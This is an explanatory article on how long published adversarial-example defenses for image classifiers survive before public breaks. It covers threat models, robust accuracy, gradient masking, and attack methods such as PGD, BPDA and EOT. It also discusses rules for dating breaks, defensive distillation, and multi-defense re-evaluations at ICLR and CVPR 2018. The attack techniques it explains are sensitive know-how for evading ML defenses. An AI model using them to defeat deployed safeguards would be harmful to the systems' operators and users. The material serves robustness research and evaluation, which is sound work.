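# How long published adversarial defenses last before they are publicly broken

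## What a defense claims and what counts as breaking it

Adversarial defenses are methods for protecting machine-learning models against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers have published such defenses since about 2014, at first mostly for image classifiers and later also for language models. Other researchers have repeatedly shown, sometimes within days and sometimes after years, that the protection was much weaker than claimed. How long a defense lasts depends on exactly what its authors claimed and how much of that claim an attack must disprove to count as a break.

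### Adversarial examples and threat models

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a panda photograph in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by the same amount, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

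Small changes to an image's pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output if an attacker chooses the direction of each one. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

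A defense needs a threat model, which is a stated limit on what the attacker knows and may change. Without one, the attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and any classifier would fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. Capabilities are usually limited by a cap on the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. Under the widely used max-norm limit (ℓ∞), the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, is often used with ε = 8/255, which lets a pixel value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. Other threat models cap the overall Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2). Neither cap makes much sense for a malware detector,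 because the altered program only has to keep working as malware.

A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, its weights and the defense. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues hold that even a black-box threat model should not depend on keeping the defense algorithm secret, for the same reason that cryptographers publish their ciphers and hide only the keys. Random numbers that the defense generates anew for each input may stay secret. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, points out that a threat model cannot reasonably allow an attacker to compute 10 or 100 steps of a search but forbid 1,000.

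*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim that anyone can test: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the rule of Carlini and colleagues, an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limits of the claim. If a paper claims protection against changes of Euclidean size up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds this size while staying small by some other measure may be useful research, but it is not a break.

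Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits are artificial and that real attackers have no reason to respect them. But they argue that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, so the test is worth passing even though it does not prove a system safe.

### Robust accuracy is a minimum, and tests can only approach it from above

Within a threat model the quantity of interest is a worst case. An input counts as correct only if no allowed change to it produces a wrong label:

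robust accuracy = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ minimum over allowed x′ of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

Here f(x′) is the label the model gives to the altered input, y is the true label, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the minimum for each input before averaging. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, with no overlap. Either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the relevant figure is 0%, because an attacker can choose the better attack for each image.

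Researchers can rarely compute this minimum for networks of realistic size. Instead, they report robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they have tried, and often they have tried only one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes accuracy under a single fixed attack as the standard benchmark figure and warns that it is sensitive to the attack's settings. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find a harmful change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true worst case and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to the attack in use.

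A defense's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used to test it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues with several automatic attacks, all under the same max-norm limit. One attack left the model with 89.48% accuracy, while a similar attack, which differs mainly in the quantity it tries to maximise, left it with 0.00%.

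Uesato and colleagues describe such a gap for the high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before classification. It had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reproduced an accuracy of 75% using adversarial examples built against the classifier without its denoiser. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier together as one network, accuracy fell to 0%. Both tests used the same model and the same limit on changes to the image, two brightness steps per pixel.

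RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, shows that these figures are provisional by listing two for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes them as the accuracy under a standard suite of attacks and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that anyone has reliably reached.

### Full breaks, partial breaks and erosion

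A full break is a public attack, within the defense's own threat model, that removes nearly all the claimed protection. A partial break removes a substantial part of it, and any smaller loss is erosion. The table illustrates each outcome with a hypothetical claim of 60% robust accuracy and a real CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein re-measured.

| Claim | After the new attack | Share of the claim lost | Name | Real counterpart (Croce and Hein) |
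|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | all | full break | 31.4% to 0.00% |
| 60% | 40% | one third | partial break | 60.6% to 36.64% |
| 60% | 58% | one thirtieth | erosion | 62.5% to 59.53% |

The baseline for judging a defense is the accuracy of an undefended model under attack, which is close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, pushes nearly all models not trained for robustness below 10% accuracy. A defense whose accuracy falls from 60% to 0% therefore gives no protection, but one that falls to 40% still gives some, though far less than claimed.

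The fall to 58% is different in kind, because somebody who relied on the claim still has almost all the robustness it promised. Small differences can also come from measurement, since some authors compute their figure on only part of the test set. And because every reported figure is an upper bound, a somewhat stronger attack will lower nearly all of them. In Croce and Hein's main experiment, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 models, but the drop exceeded ten percentage points for only 13. If any drop counted as a break, almost every defense would be broken, and the break date would show little more than when attack software next had a routine improvement.

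There is no agreed line between erosion and a partial break. A cut-off at ten percentage points would miss some cases. One model by Rice and colleagues fell from a claimed 28.1% accuracy under attack to 18.95% on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark. That drop is about nine points, but it is a third of the claimed accuracy.

When a defense combines several methods, whether it counts as broken also depends on what it is compared with. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it had a reported accuracy under attack of 80% on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues brought down to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% under the same limit, so the encoding added no protection. Measured by what the encoding added, the break is complete, even though the combined defense kept some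 accuracy.

### Gradient-based attacks and obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the same mathematics as training. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x with true label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss fastest.

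The fast gradient sign method, with which Goodfellow and colleagues turned the panda into a gibbon, takes one step of size ε in that direction. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers wanted speed and did not mean it to find the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger successor. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x and repeats

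xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

where α is a small step size and "clip" pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the limit. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions the last point is the candidate adversarial example.

All of this depends on a usable gradient, and a model can lack one while having as many adversarial examples as before. The simplest case is a very confident model. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, flattens as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and the computer then rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a model by Atzmon and colleagues. When they divided the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD began to work.

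The general name for this failure is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design causes it, and they distinguish three types.

Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression of the image before classification. Attackers get around them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended model unchanged but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Because a compressed image looks much like the original, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the operation did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds.

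A defense has stochastic gradients when it uses randomness, for instance by resizing and padding each image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next draw. Attackers get around this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws at each step. Ten draws per step were enough against one defense that randomly switched off parts of the network.

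Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defenses that run a long loop before classifying, typically one that adjusts the image step by step towards images to which a generative model assigns high probability. The gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it is computed back through all those steps. The attacker can again use BPDA, or can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It makes small random changes to the whole image and uses the differences in output to choose its next step.

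Obfuscated gradients leave signs that a reader can look for in a defense paper. A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps, or black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attacker allowed unlimited changes still fails on some images. None of this should happen if the attack's gradient search is working. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine white-box defenses at a single 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and the problem persists. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, still lists gradient masking as unsettled, citing work by Kassis and colleagues that found evaluators had been computing incorrect gradients for defenses that clean images with diffusion models.

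### Adaptive attacks

BPDA and EOT work because the attacker has looked at the defense first. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense and restricted only by the threat model. Carlini explains the need for adaptive attacks with a toy cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. After someone breaks it by shifting the letters back, the designer changes the shift to 14 and can truthfully say that the known attack no longer works, although shifting back by 14 would break the new cipher.

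Breaking a defense can require only a small change to an existing attack. Song and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial images by flagging those to which a generative model assigns low probability. Uesato and colleagues confirmed that this caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then added one term to the attack's objective to favor images that were both misclassified and probable under the generative model, and the detector caught none of the resulting images at the same threshold.

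Fixed attacks are still useful as a first test, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) doubt that anyone can automate the rest of the evaluation. In their experience, authors often reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense without adjusting it for the new one, and report that it fails. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds a similar problem in a neighbouring field. Researchers had tested defenses against the reconstruction of training images only with fixed attacks, and simple adaptive changes to the attacks recover substantially more.

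### Certified defenses and the question of time

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction for a given input. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is sometimes close to the upper bound given by attacks. For a model by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an attack result of 93.96%. If the proof is correct, future attacks within the threat model can lower the second figure by at most 0.64 points.

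Carlini and colleagues note that proofs of robustness generally cover only a specific set of inputs. They also note that in 2019 the best uncertified defenses appeared far more robust than anything researchers could certify.

Uncertified defenses have no such floor. A released model's true robust accuracy is fixed at release, and only the set of attacks people have tried changes afterwards. The time until such a defense is broken includes both the wait for somebody competent to make a serious attempt and the time that attempt takes to succeed. A weak defense that nobody bothers to attack can therefore outlast a much better one that an expert attacks in its first week.

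## How the publication date and the break date are fixed

The time to break is the gap between a defense's publication date and its break date, and there are several reasonable ways to choose each date. Defenses and attacks often appear first as preprints and months later as conference talks. For defensive distillation, one of the best-known early defenses, the time to break ranges from under two months to just over eighteen, depending on which dates are used.

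### The possible dates

| Clock | Event | What the date measures | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First preprint | When anyone could first read the method | Submission history on a preprint server |
| Start | Public conference submission | The same, at conferences that publish papers under review | OpenReview, a public reviewing site |
| Start | Acceptance | When reviewers endorsed the paper | Conference notices, often without an exact day |
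| Start | Code release | When outsiders could attack the authors' own implementation | History of the code repository |
| Start | Presentation | When the conference audience heard of the defense | Conference program |
| End | Private notice | When the defense's authors learned of the attack | Private messages, seldom published |
| End | Public review comment | When readers of the review page could learn of it | Time stamp on OpenReview |
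| End | Blog post or attack code | When outsiders could first try the attack | Date of the post, history of the repository |
| End | Preprint | When a full written account was available | Submission history |
| End | Peer-reviewed paper | When reviewers had endorsed the attack | Conference proceedings |

Researchers choose when to release a preprint or a blog post. Acceptance, presentation and proceedings dates also depend on the conference calendar, which can add most of a year. The study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses came out as a preprint on 19 February 2020, but its poster session at NeurIPS was on 9 December. Dating the breaks by the conference would add almost ten months to each defense's apparent lifetime.

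Code dates are useful because a paper can leave out details on which the defense depends, but they can also mislead. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) worked from source code that the defense's developers had shared with him, so a public release date would not show when he could start. Attack code can also lack a date, as on *Defensive Distillation Attack Code*, the web page that offers the programs used against distillation.

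A break could first become public in a review comment, since some conferences let anyone comment on a paper during review. However, there seems to be no confirmed case of a dated OpenReview comment that reported a break before any paper did. The closest candidate concerns "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, a short paper that attacks this defense, is dated 22 November 2024 and cites an OpenReview comment from the same year as a concurrent evaluation. The citation gives no day, so it is unclear which came first. Even an earlier comment would count as a break only if it described the attack well enough for others to repeat it.

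### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to protect a classifier by training it in two rounds. A network that reads handwritten digits computes a raw score zᵢ for each digit i and turns the ten scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

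The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender first trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities. An untidy 7 might be labeled "80% a 7, 20% a 1". The defender then trains a second network on these soft labels at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 before using it.

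The researchers tested distillation with their own attack, which changes pixels in pairs, setting them fully on or fully off. The attack stops once it has changed more than 112 pixels, when they judged the change detectable. On the MNIST digits, distillation cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to less than 0.5%. They also reported that it shrank the gradients used to create adversarial examples by a factor of 10³⁰, which a reader today would take as a warning of gradient masking.

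*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the attack had failed. Because the second network is trained with its scores divided by 100, it learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. The absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. The original attack chose pixels by their effect on the scores and treated all changes in score as equally important. For example, it gave weight to moving a rival digit's score between −100 and −90, although either score means a probability of practically zero. This flaw made the attack fail when the scores were much larger. If an attacker followed the probabilities instead, the gradient would vanish because the network had become so confident.

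Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with small changes. To restore the gradient, they divided the scores by T before applying the softmax and used the resulting probabilities to guide the attack. Croce and Hein later did much the same with another overconfident model. Carlini and Wagner also simplified the formula for ranking pixels and changed one pixel at a time. The new attack produced its target label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, well under the limit of 112. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks, but the result still leaves almost none of the claimed protection on MNIST.

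Papernot and colleagues posted their preprint on 14 November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016. Carlini and Wagner's note is dated 14 July 2016. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed on 16 August. It contains three new attacks, one for each of three common ways to measure the size of a change, and all three succeeded on 100% of images. The program of the 2017 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which opened on 22 May, lists this paper.

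| Clock starts | First break note, 14 July 2016 | Fuller attack paper, 16 August 2016 | Its publication, 22 May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint, 14 November 2015 | 243 days (8.0 months) | 276 days (9.1 months) | 555 days (18.2 months) |
| Conference talk, 24 May 2016 | 51 days (1.7 months) | 84 days (2.8 months) | 363 days (11.9 months) |

The longest of these intervals is about eleven times the shortest, although the defense and the attackers are the same throughout. The 363-day figure is a particularly poor measure of how quickly the attackers worked, because both papers appeared at the same annual symposium and the gap between them had to be close to a whole number of years.

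Secondary sources introduce further errors. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and indexes papers, dates *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to 22 March 2017. That is the date of the second version, and using it would lengthen the time to break to 16 months. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) says that researchers commonly credit the August attack as the first to overcome distillation. The July note, by the same two people, came 33 days earlier.

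### The dating rule

The publication date is the day a defense first appeared publicly, as a preprint or a conference submission. The break date is the day the first public document of any kind describing a checkable attack appeared. An attack is checkable if an outsider can repeat it from the description or the code. By these definitions, defensive distillation was published on 14 November 2015 and broken on 14 July 2016, so its time to break was eight months.

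A defense's lifetime starts with its first public version because outsiders can begin work on an attack from that day. But authors sometimes change a method between preprint and conference. If an attack works only on something they added later, the lifetime has to start with the version that contains the addition.

The earliest checkable document comes closest to the day the attack first worked, though it may be unreviewed. Carlini and Wagner's July note was a short preprint, but they released their code with it so that anyone could rerun the experiment, and their August paper confirmed the result with stronger attacks. Waiting for peer review would have added ten months to the defense's apparent life.

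A second figure is the number of days from the conference talk to the break, which is 51 for distillation. It is useful for defenses that had no preprint, and it shows whether a defense had already failed when its authors presented it. The figure is negative if the break came before the talk. For example, Carlini posted his screen recording on 15 September 2020, when the defense he had broken was still awaiting publication at CCS 2020, a computer security conference.

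### Revisions, disputes and other hard cases

Authors sometimes repair a defense after a break. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to deal with numerical instabilities in the original. A published repair should count as a new defense with its own publication date, while the original keeps its break date. Otherwise each new version would restart the measurement, and a defense could never count as permanently broken. A repair that authors mention but do not publish has no date, since outsiders cannot test it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a claimed but unpublished repair to Sabre, a defense that its authors had already changed once in response to an attack.

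A defense can also be broken in stages. Suppose a defense is published with a claimed robust accuracy of 60%, an attack reduces this to 40% three months later, and another reduces it to zero fourteen months after publication. A case list needs both the three-month time to the partial break and the fourteen-month time to the full break. With only the partial break recorded, the defense would look weaker than it was for most of that period, and the full break alone would not show that a third of the claimed accuracy was lost in the first three months.

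Defensive distillation comes close to this pattern. Papernot and colleagues had tested two networks, but the July note covers only MNIST. In August Carlini and Wagner also attacked distilled networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. July is the better break date, because the MNIST figure was the headline claim and the flaw explained in the note comes from the training method itself. A strict reader could treat July as a break of the MNIST result alone and date the full break to August, a difference of only about a month.

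Disputes are harder to settle because the attackers can be wrong too. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reported a full break, but the defender found a bug in the attack. The corrected attack cut the claimed accuracy from 48% to 14% in one test and from 62% to 11% in another. Those are reductions of 71% and 82%, so the attack counts as a partial break and keeps its original date. If it had removed almost none of the accuracy, it would not count as a break. The defender could find the bug because the attackers had described their work in enough detail, which is a good reason to insist on attacks that others can check.

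When neither side concedes, a case list should mark the break as disputed and give both accuracy figures. A later paper supporting a defense does not always dispute the break, though. On 19 July, five days after the break note, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at temperature 100. But they considered only two older attacks and did not mention the new one, so both sets of results can be true.

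Papernot and McDaniel's report matters for the threat model because it added a claim about the max-norm limit. The original case for distillation rested mainly on attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount, and the July note used the same kind of attack. Their report concerned the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly. The July attack could not refute the added claim, but one of the three attacks in Carlini and Wagner's August paper did, since it minimizes the largest change to any pixel and succeeded on every image. Counted separately, the added claim lasted 28 days.

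The August paper also contains an attack that keeps the Euclidean size of the change small. Carlini and Wagner note that the argument for distillation had covered only the other two measures, so this attack alone would not have counted as a break.

Private disclosure makes the public break date somewhat later than the break itself. Attackers often write to a defense's authors before publishing, partly as a courtesy and partly to check that they have understood the method. In their July note, Carlini and Wagner cite a personal communication from the defense's authors about how they had computed gradients, so the two groups had been in touch by then. Carlini and Wagner do not say when this contact took place, or whether the defense's authors already knew of the attack. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, posted on 6 May 2024, Carlini (2024) says that he notified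 the authors first and that they had already proposed a new component.

The delay between finding an attack and publishing it can be longer when researchers attack several defenses and publish all the results together. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) writes that he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking the 13 defenses in the study with Tramèr. An attack found in the first week would have stayed private for most of that time. All 13 defenses also share one break date, so their times to break differ only because they were published on different dates, not because some were harder to break.

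The time until somebody had a working attack is at most the public time to break, and usually a little shorter, because an attack may exist for a few weeks before it is published. Those weeks make little difference for a defense that stood for eight months, but they matter a great deal for one that apparently stood for six weeks, since the attack may have existed for half of that time.

### What happens to the defense paper

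Papers on broken defenses usually carry no notice of the break. In slides from 2020, Tramèr counted about 40 publicly broken white-box defenses. One of those papers had been retracted and another amended, about 5% in total.

A retraction normally signals misconduct or a serious error, but many defense papers report their experiments accurately and draw the wrong conclusions from them. For example, Papernot and colleagues' attack really did fail on distilled networks. Preprint servers let authors add a warning in a new version, which is easy and implies no misconduct, but authors have little incentive to do so once the conference has accepted the paper.

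The defensive distillation preprint is typical in not recording the break. Papernot and colleagues last revised *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* on 14 March 2016, four months before the break, and its abstract still reports a fall in attack success from 95% to less than 0.5%. Later literature is not always reliable either. The 2018 survey, published about a year and a half after the July note, says only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against distillation.

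The lack of a known break is weak evidence that a defense still works. Finding a break requires searching the later papers that cite the defense, and even that search may miss a break that appeared only in a blog post or code repository. Some defenses counted as censored cases, meaning those with no known break, have probably been broken in work that is hard to find, so their minimum lifetimes will be too long. This error is likely to be worst for obscure defenses, because few people would notice or cite an attack on them.

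## Studies that broke many image-classifier defenses at once

Some defenses have no known break only because no expert ever attacked them. Batch re-evaluations reduce this problem because one team first chooses several published defenses, then makes a serious attempt to break each one and reports all the results together. Five such studies appeared between 2017 and 2022. They cover 43 defenses, and all but two protected less than their papers had suggested.

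| Break date | Defenses | How the attackers chose them | Outcome | Age at the break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 10 detection methods | Proposals from seven papers of the previous year | All 10 broken | 1 to 9 months |
| February 2018 | 9 defenses at ICLR 2018 | Every accepted white-box defense without a proof | 6 full breaks, 1 partial break, 2 held | About 3 months for the 7 broken ones |
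| April 2018 | 2 defenses at CVPR 2018 | Both white-box defenses at the conference | Both cut to 0% | 3 and 4 months |
| February 2020 | 13 defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Accepted papers, one for each idea | All 13 weakened, most to the level of a baseline model | 2 to 24 months |
| February 2022 | 9 defenses that adapt to each input | A varied selection of recent methods | 4 lost over half the claimed accuracy, 5 lost 7% to 17% | 4 to 16 months |

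ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the leading machine-learning conferences, and CVPR is a leading computer-vision conference. Each defense's age is measured in calendar months from its first known public version.

### Ten detection methods

By 2017 attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such methods from seven papers. Gong and colleagues had trained a second network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues had added an extra class for adversarial images to the classifier itself. Feinman and colleagues had run the classifier with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, expecting its outputs to vary more for adversarial images.

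Carlini and Wagner tried attackers with three levels of knowledge. The oblivious attacker does not know that a detector exists. The black-box attacker knows the method and how the defender trained it but has no access to the trained detector, while the white-box attacker has that access too. The white-box attacks broke all ten methods, and six of the ten became much less effective even against the oblivious attacker, who only had to produce images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

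They also counted an attack as successful only if it left the detector no better than random guessing, so that even a detector allowed to reject half of all ordinary images would catch only half of the adversarial ones. This test was strict because a usable detector would need a false-alarm rate well below 1%, and a much weaker attack would be enough to defeat it.

The detection papers did not share a limit on how far an attacker could change an image, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger the changes had to be to defeat each method than to fool an unprotected network. For five of the ten methods, they did not have to be larger. Dropout did best, requiring changes 85% larger on MNIST and 95% larger on CIFAR-10. Even with that increase, the changes on CIFAR-10 are so small that the altered images still look like the originals, though by a strict standard dropout could be considered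 only partially broken.

Hendrycks and Gimpel released the oldest of the seven papers in August 2016, and Gong and colleagues released the newest in April 2017. The methods had therefore lasted between one and nine months when they were broken in May 2017.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues set out to test every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, except those with mathematical proofs. Because they didn't select defenses by how weak they looked, the proportion they broke is a real failure rate for this group.

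According to ICLR, submissions closed on 27 October 2017, authors learned the decisions on 29 January 2018, and the conference opened on 30 April. The preprint reporting the breaks appeared on 1 February 2018.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public submission to break | 27 October 2017 | 1 February 2018 | 97 days |
| Acceptance to break | 29 January 2018 | 1 February 2018 | 3 days |
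| Break to conference | 1 February 2018 | 30 April 2018 | 88 days |

The first interval is the time to break as defined earlier. Submitted papers were open to discussion on OpenReview, so outsiders could start working on an attack about three months before the conference announced its decisions. A defense that also had an earlier preprint would have lasted slightly longer than 97 days.

The three-day interval is a poor measure of how long the attacks took. Athalye and colleagues wrote their own implementations of the defenses and devised new attack techniques. They can hardly have done this for seven defenses in three days, so most of the work must have come before the acceptances. The interval does show that the reviewers had approved seven defenses that outsiders were already close to breaking.

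Some of the defenses could have lasted less than 97 days, because ICLR let authors revise their papers during the discussion with reviewers, which ended on 5 January. If an author added an essential component on the last day, that version of the defense went unbroken for only 27 days.

The table gives the results from the first preprint. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and aimed for a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder.

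| Defense | What it does | Benchmark | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into strings of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial images from how their neighbors lie inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image first | ImageNet | 1% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
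| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and borders at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | MNIST | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Four of these defenses (thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) had also been proposed in a version combined with adversarial training, but the table shows each defense alone. In their ICML slides, Athalye and colleagues say that they did not usually test such combinations, and that in some cases the combination was weaker than adversarial training by itself. The missing tests are a gap in the study. Adding adversarial training to a useless defense should normally leave some robustness, as it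 did with thermometer encoding, so a score of 0% sometimes understates the robustness of the combined version.

Thermometer encoding also shows that the evidence against a defense can be in its own paper. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) reported that the method raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. But accuracy fell to 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial images made for a different model. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is one sign of obfuscated gradients. Buckman and colleagues still presented the method as a poster at the conference about three months after it was broken, with the same claim of increased robustness in the abstract.

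### Seven of eight, or seven of nine

The first preprint reports that seven of eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients and that the attacks circumvented all seven. The final paper, published at ICML the same year, reports that seven of nine defenses relied on them and that the attacks broke six completely and one partially.

The first change in the final paper is a ninth defense, cascade adversarial training by Na and colleagues, which is a variant of adversarial training and does not obfuscate gradients. The number of defenses with obfuscated gradients stayed at seven while the total rose from eight to nine, which lowered the share of defenses that were broken from 88% to 78%.

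The other change concerns Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model trained to produce handwritten digits. Before classifying an image, the defense searches for the most similar image the model can produce and classifies that one instead. In principle, the defense should leave images the model can produce unchanged, so an attacker can look for adversarial examples among them. Such examples exist, and if the search were exact, they would reduce the defense's accuracy to 0%. But the search is approximate, so it returns a slightly different image even when the input came from the model, and the difference is often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues needed another attack against the defense as it actually runs, and that attack succeeded on only 45% of images. They therefore downgraded the result to a partial break and listed Defense-GAN in their slides as a challenge for other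 attackers.

A case list should therefore record Defense-GAN as partially broken on 1 February 2018 and note that the first preprint overstated the result. The correction supports the other six results, because the researchers reconsidered their attacks and withdrew the claim that did not hold. Before publishing, they also reproduced each defense's original results against the weaker attacks in its paper and shared their findings with its authors.

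Both defenses that held use adversarial training. The attackers wrote that they could not substantially invalidate any of the claims Madry and colleagues made for their version. They also note that it gives only limited protection against image changes measured differently from those used in training.

### The CVPR 2018 defenses and the oblivious attacker

Two months later, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) broke the only two white-box defenses that CVPR had accepted. One was Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The other was the high-level guided denoiser, which Uesato and colleagues had also attacked. Existing attack techniques reduced accuracy to 0% for both defenses while changing each pixel by at most four brightness steps, a tighter limit than in either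 defense paper. The attacks could also force a chosen wrong label on 97% of images against Pixel Deflection and on every image against the denoiser.

Pixel Deflection had been public since January 2018 and the denoiser since December 2017, so they were about three and four months old when they were broken in April. CVPR took place in June, after both breaks.

The denoiser is a difficult case for the rule that an attack must stay within the defense's own threat model. Its designers claimed protection only against an attacker who does not know the denoiser is there, and they wrote that their "white-box attacks" should be called oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Athalye and Carlini's attacker does know about the denoiser, so under a strict reading of the rule, their attack does not count as a break.

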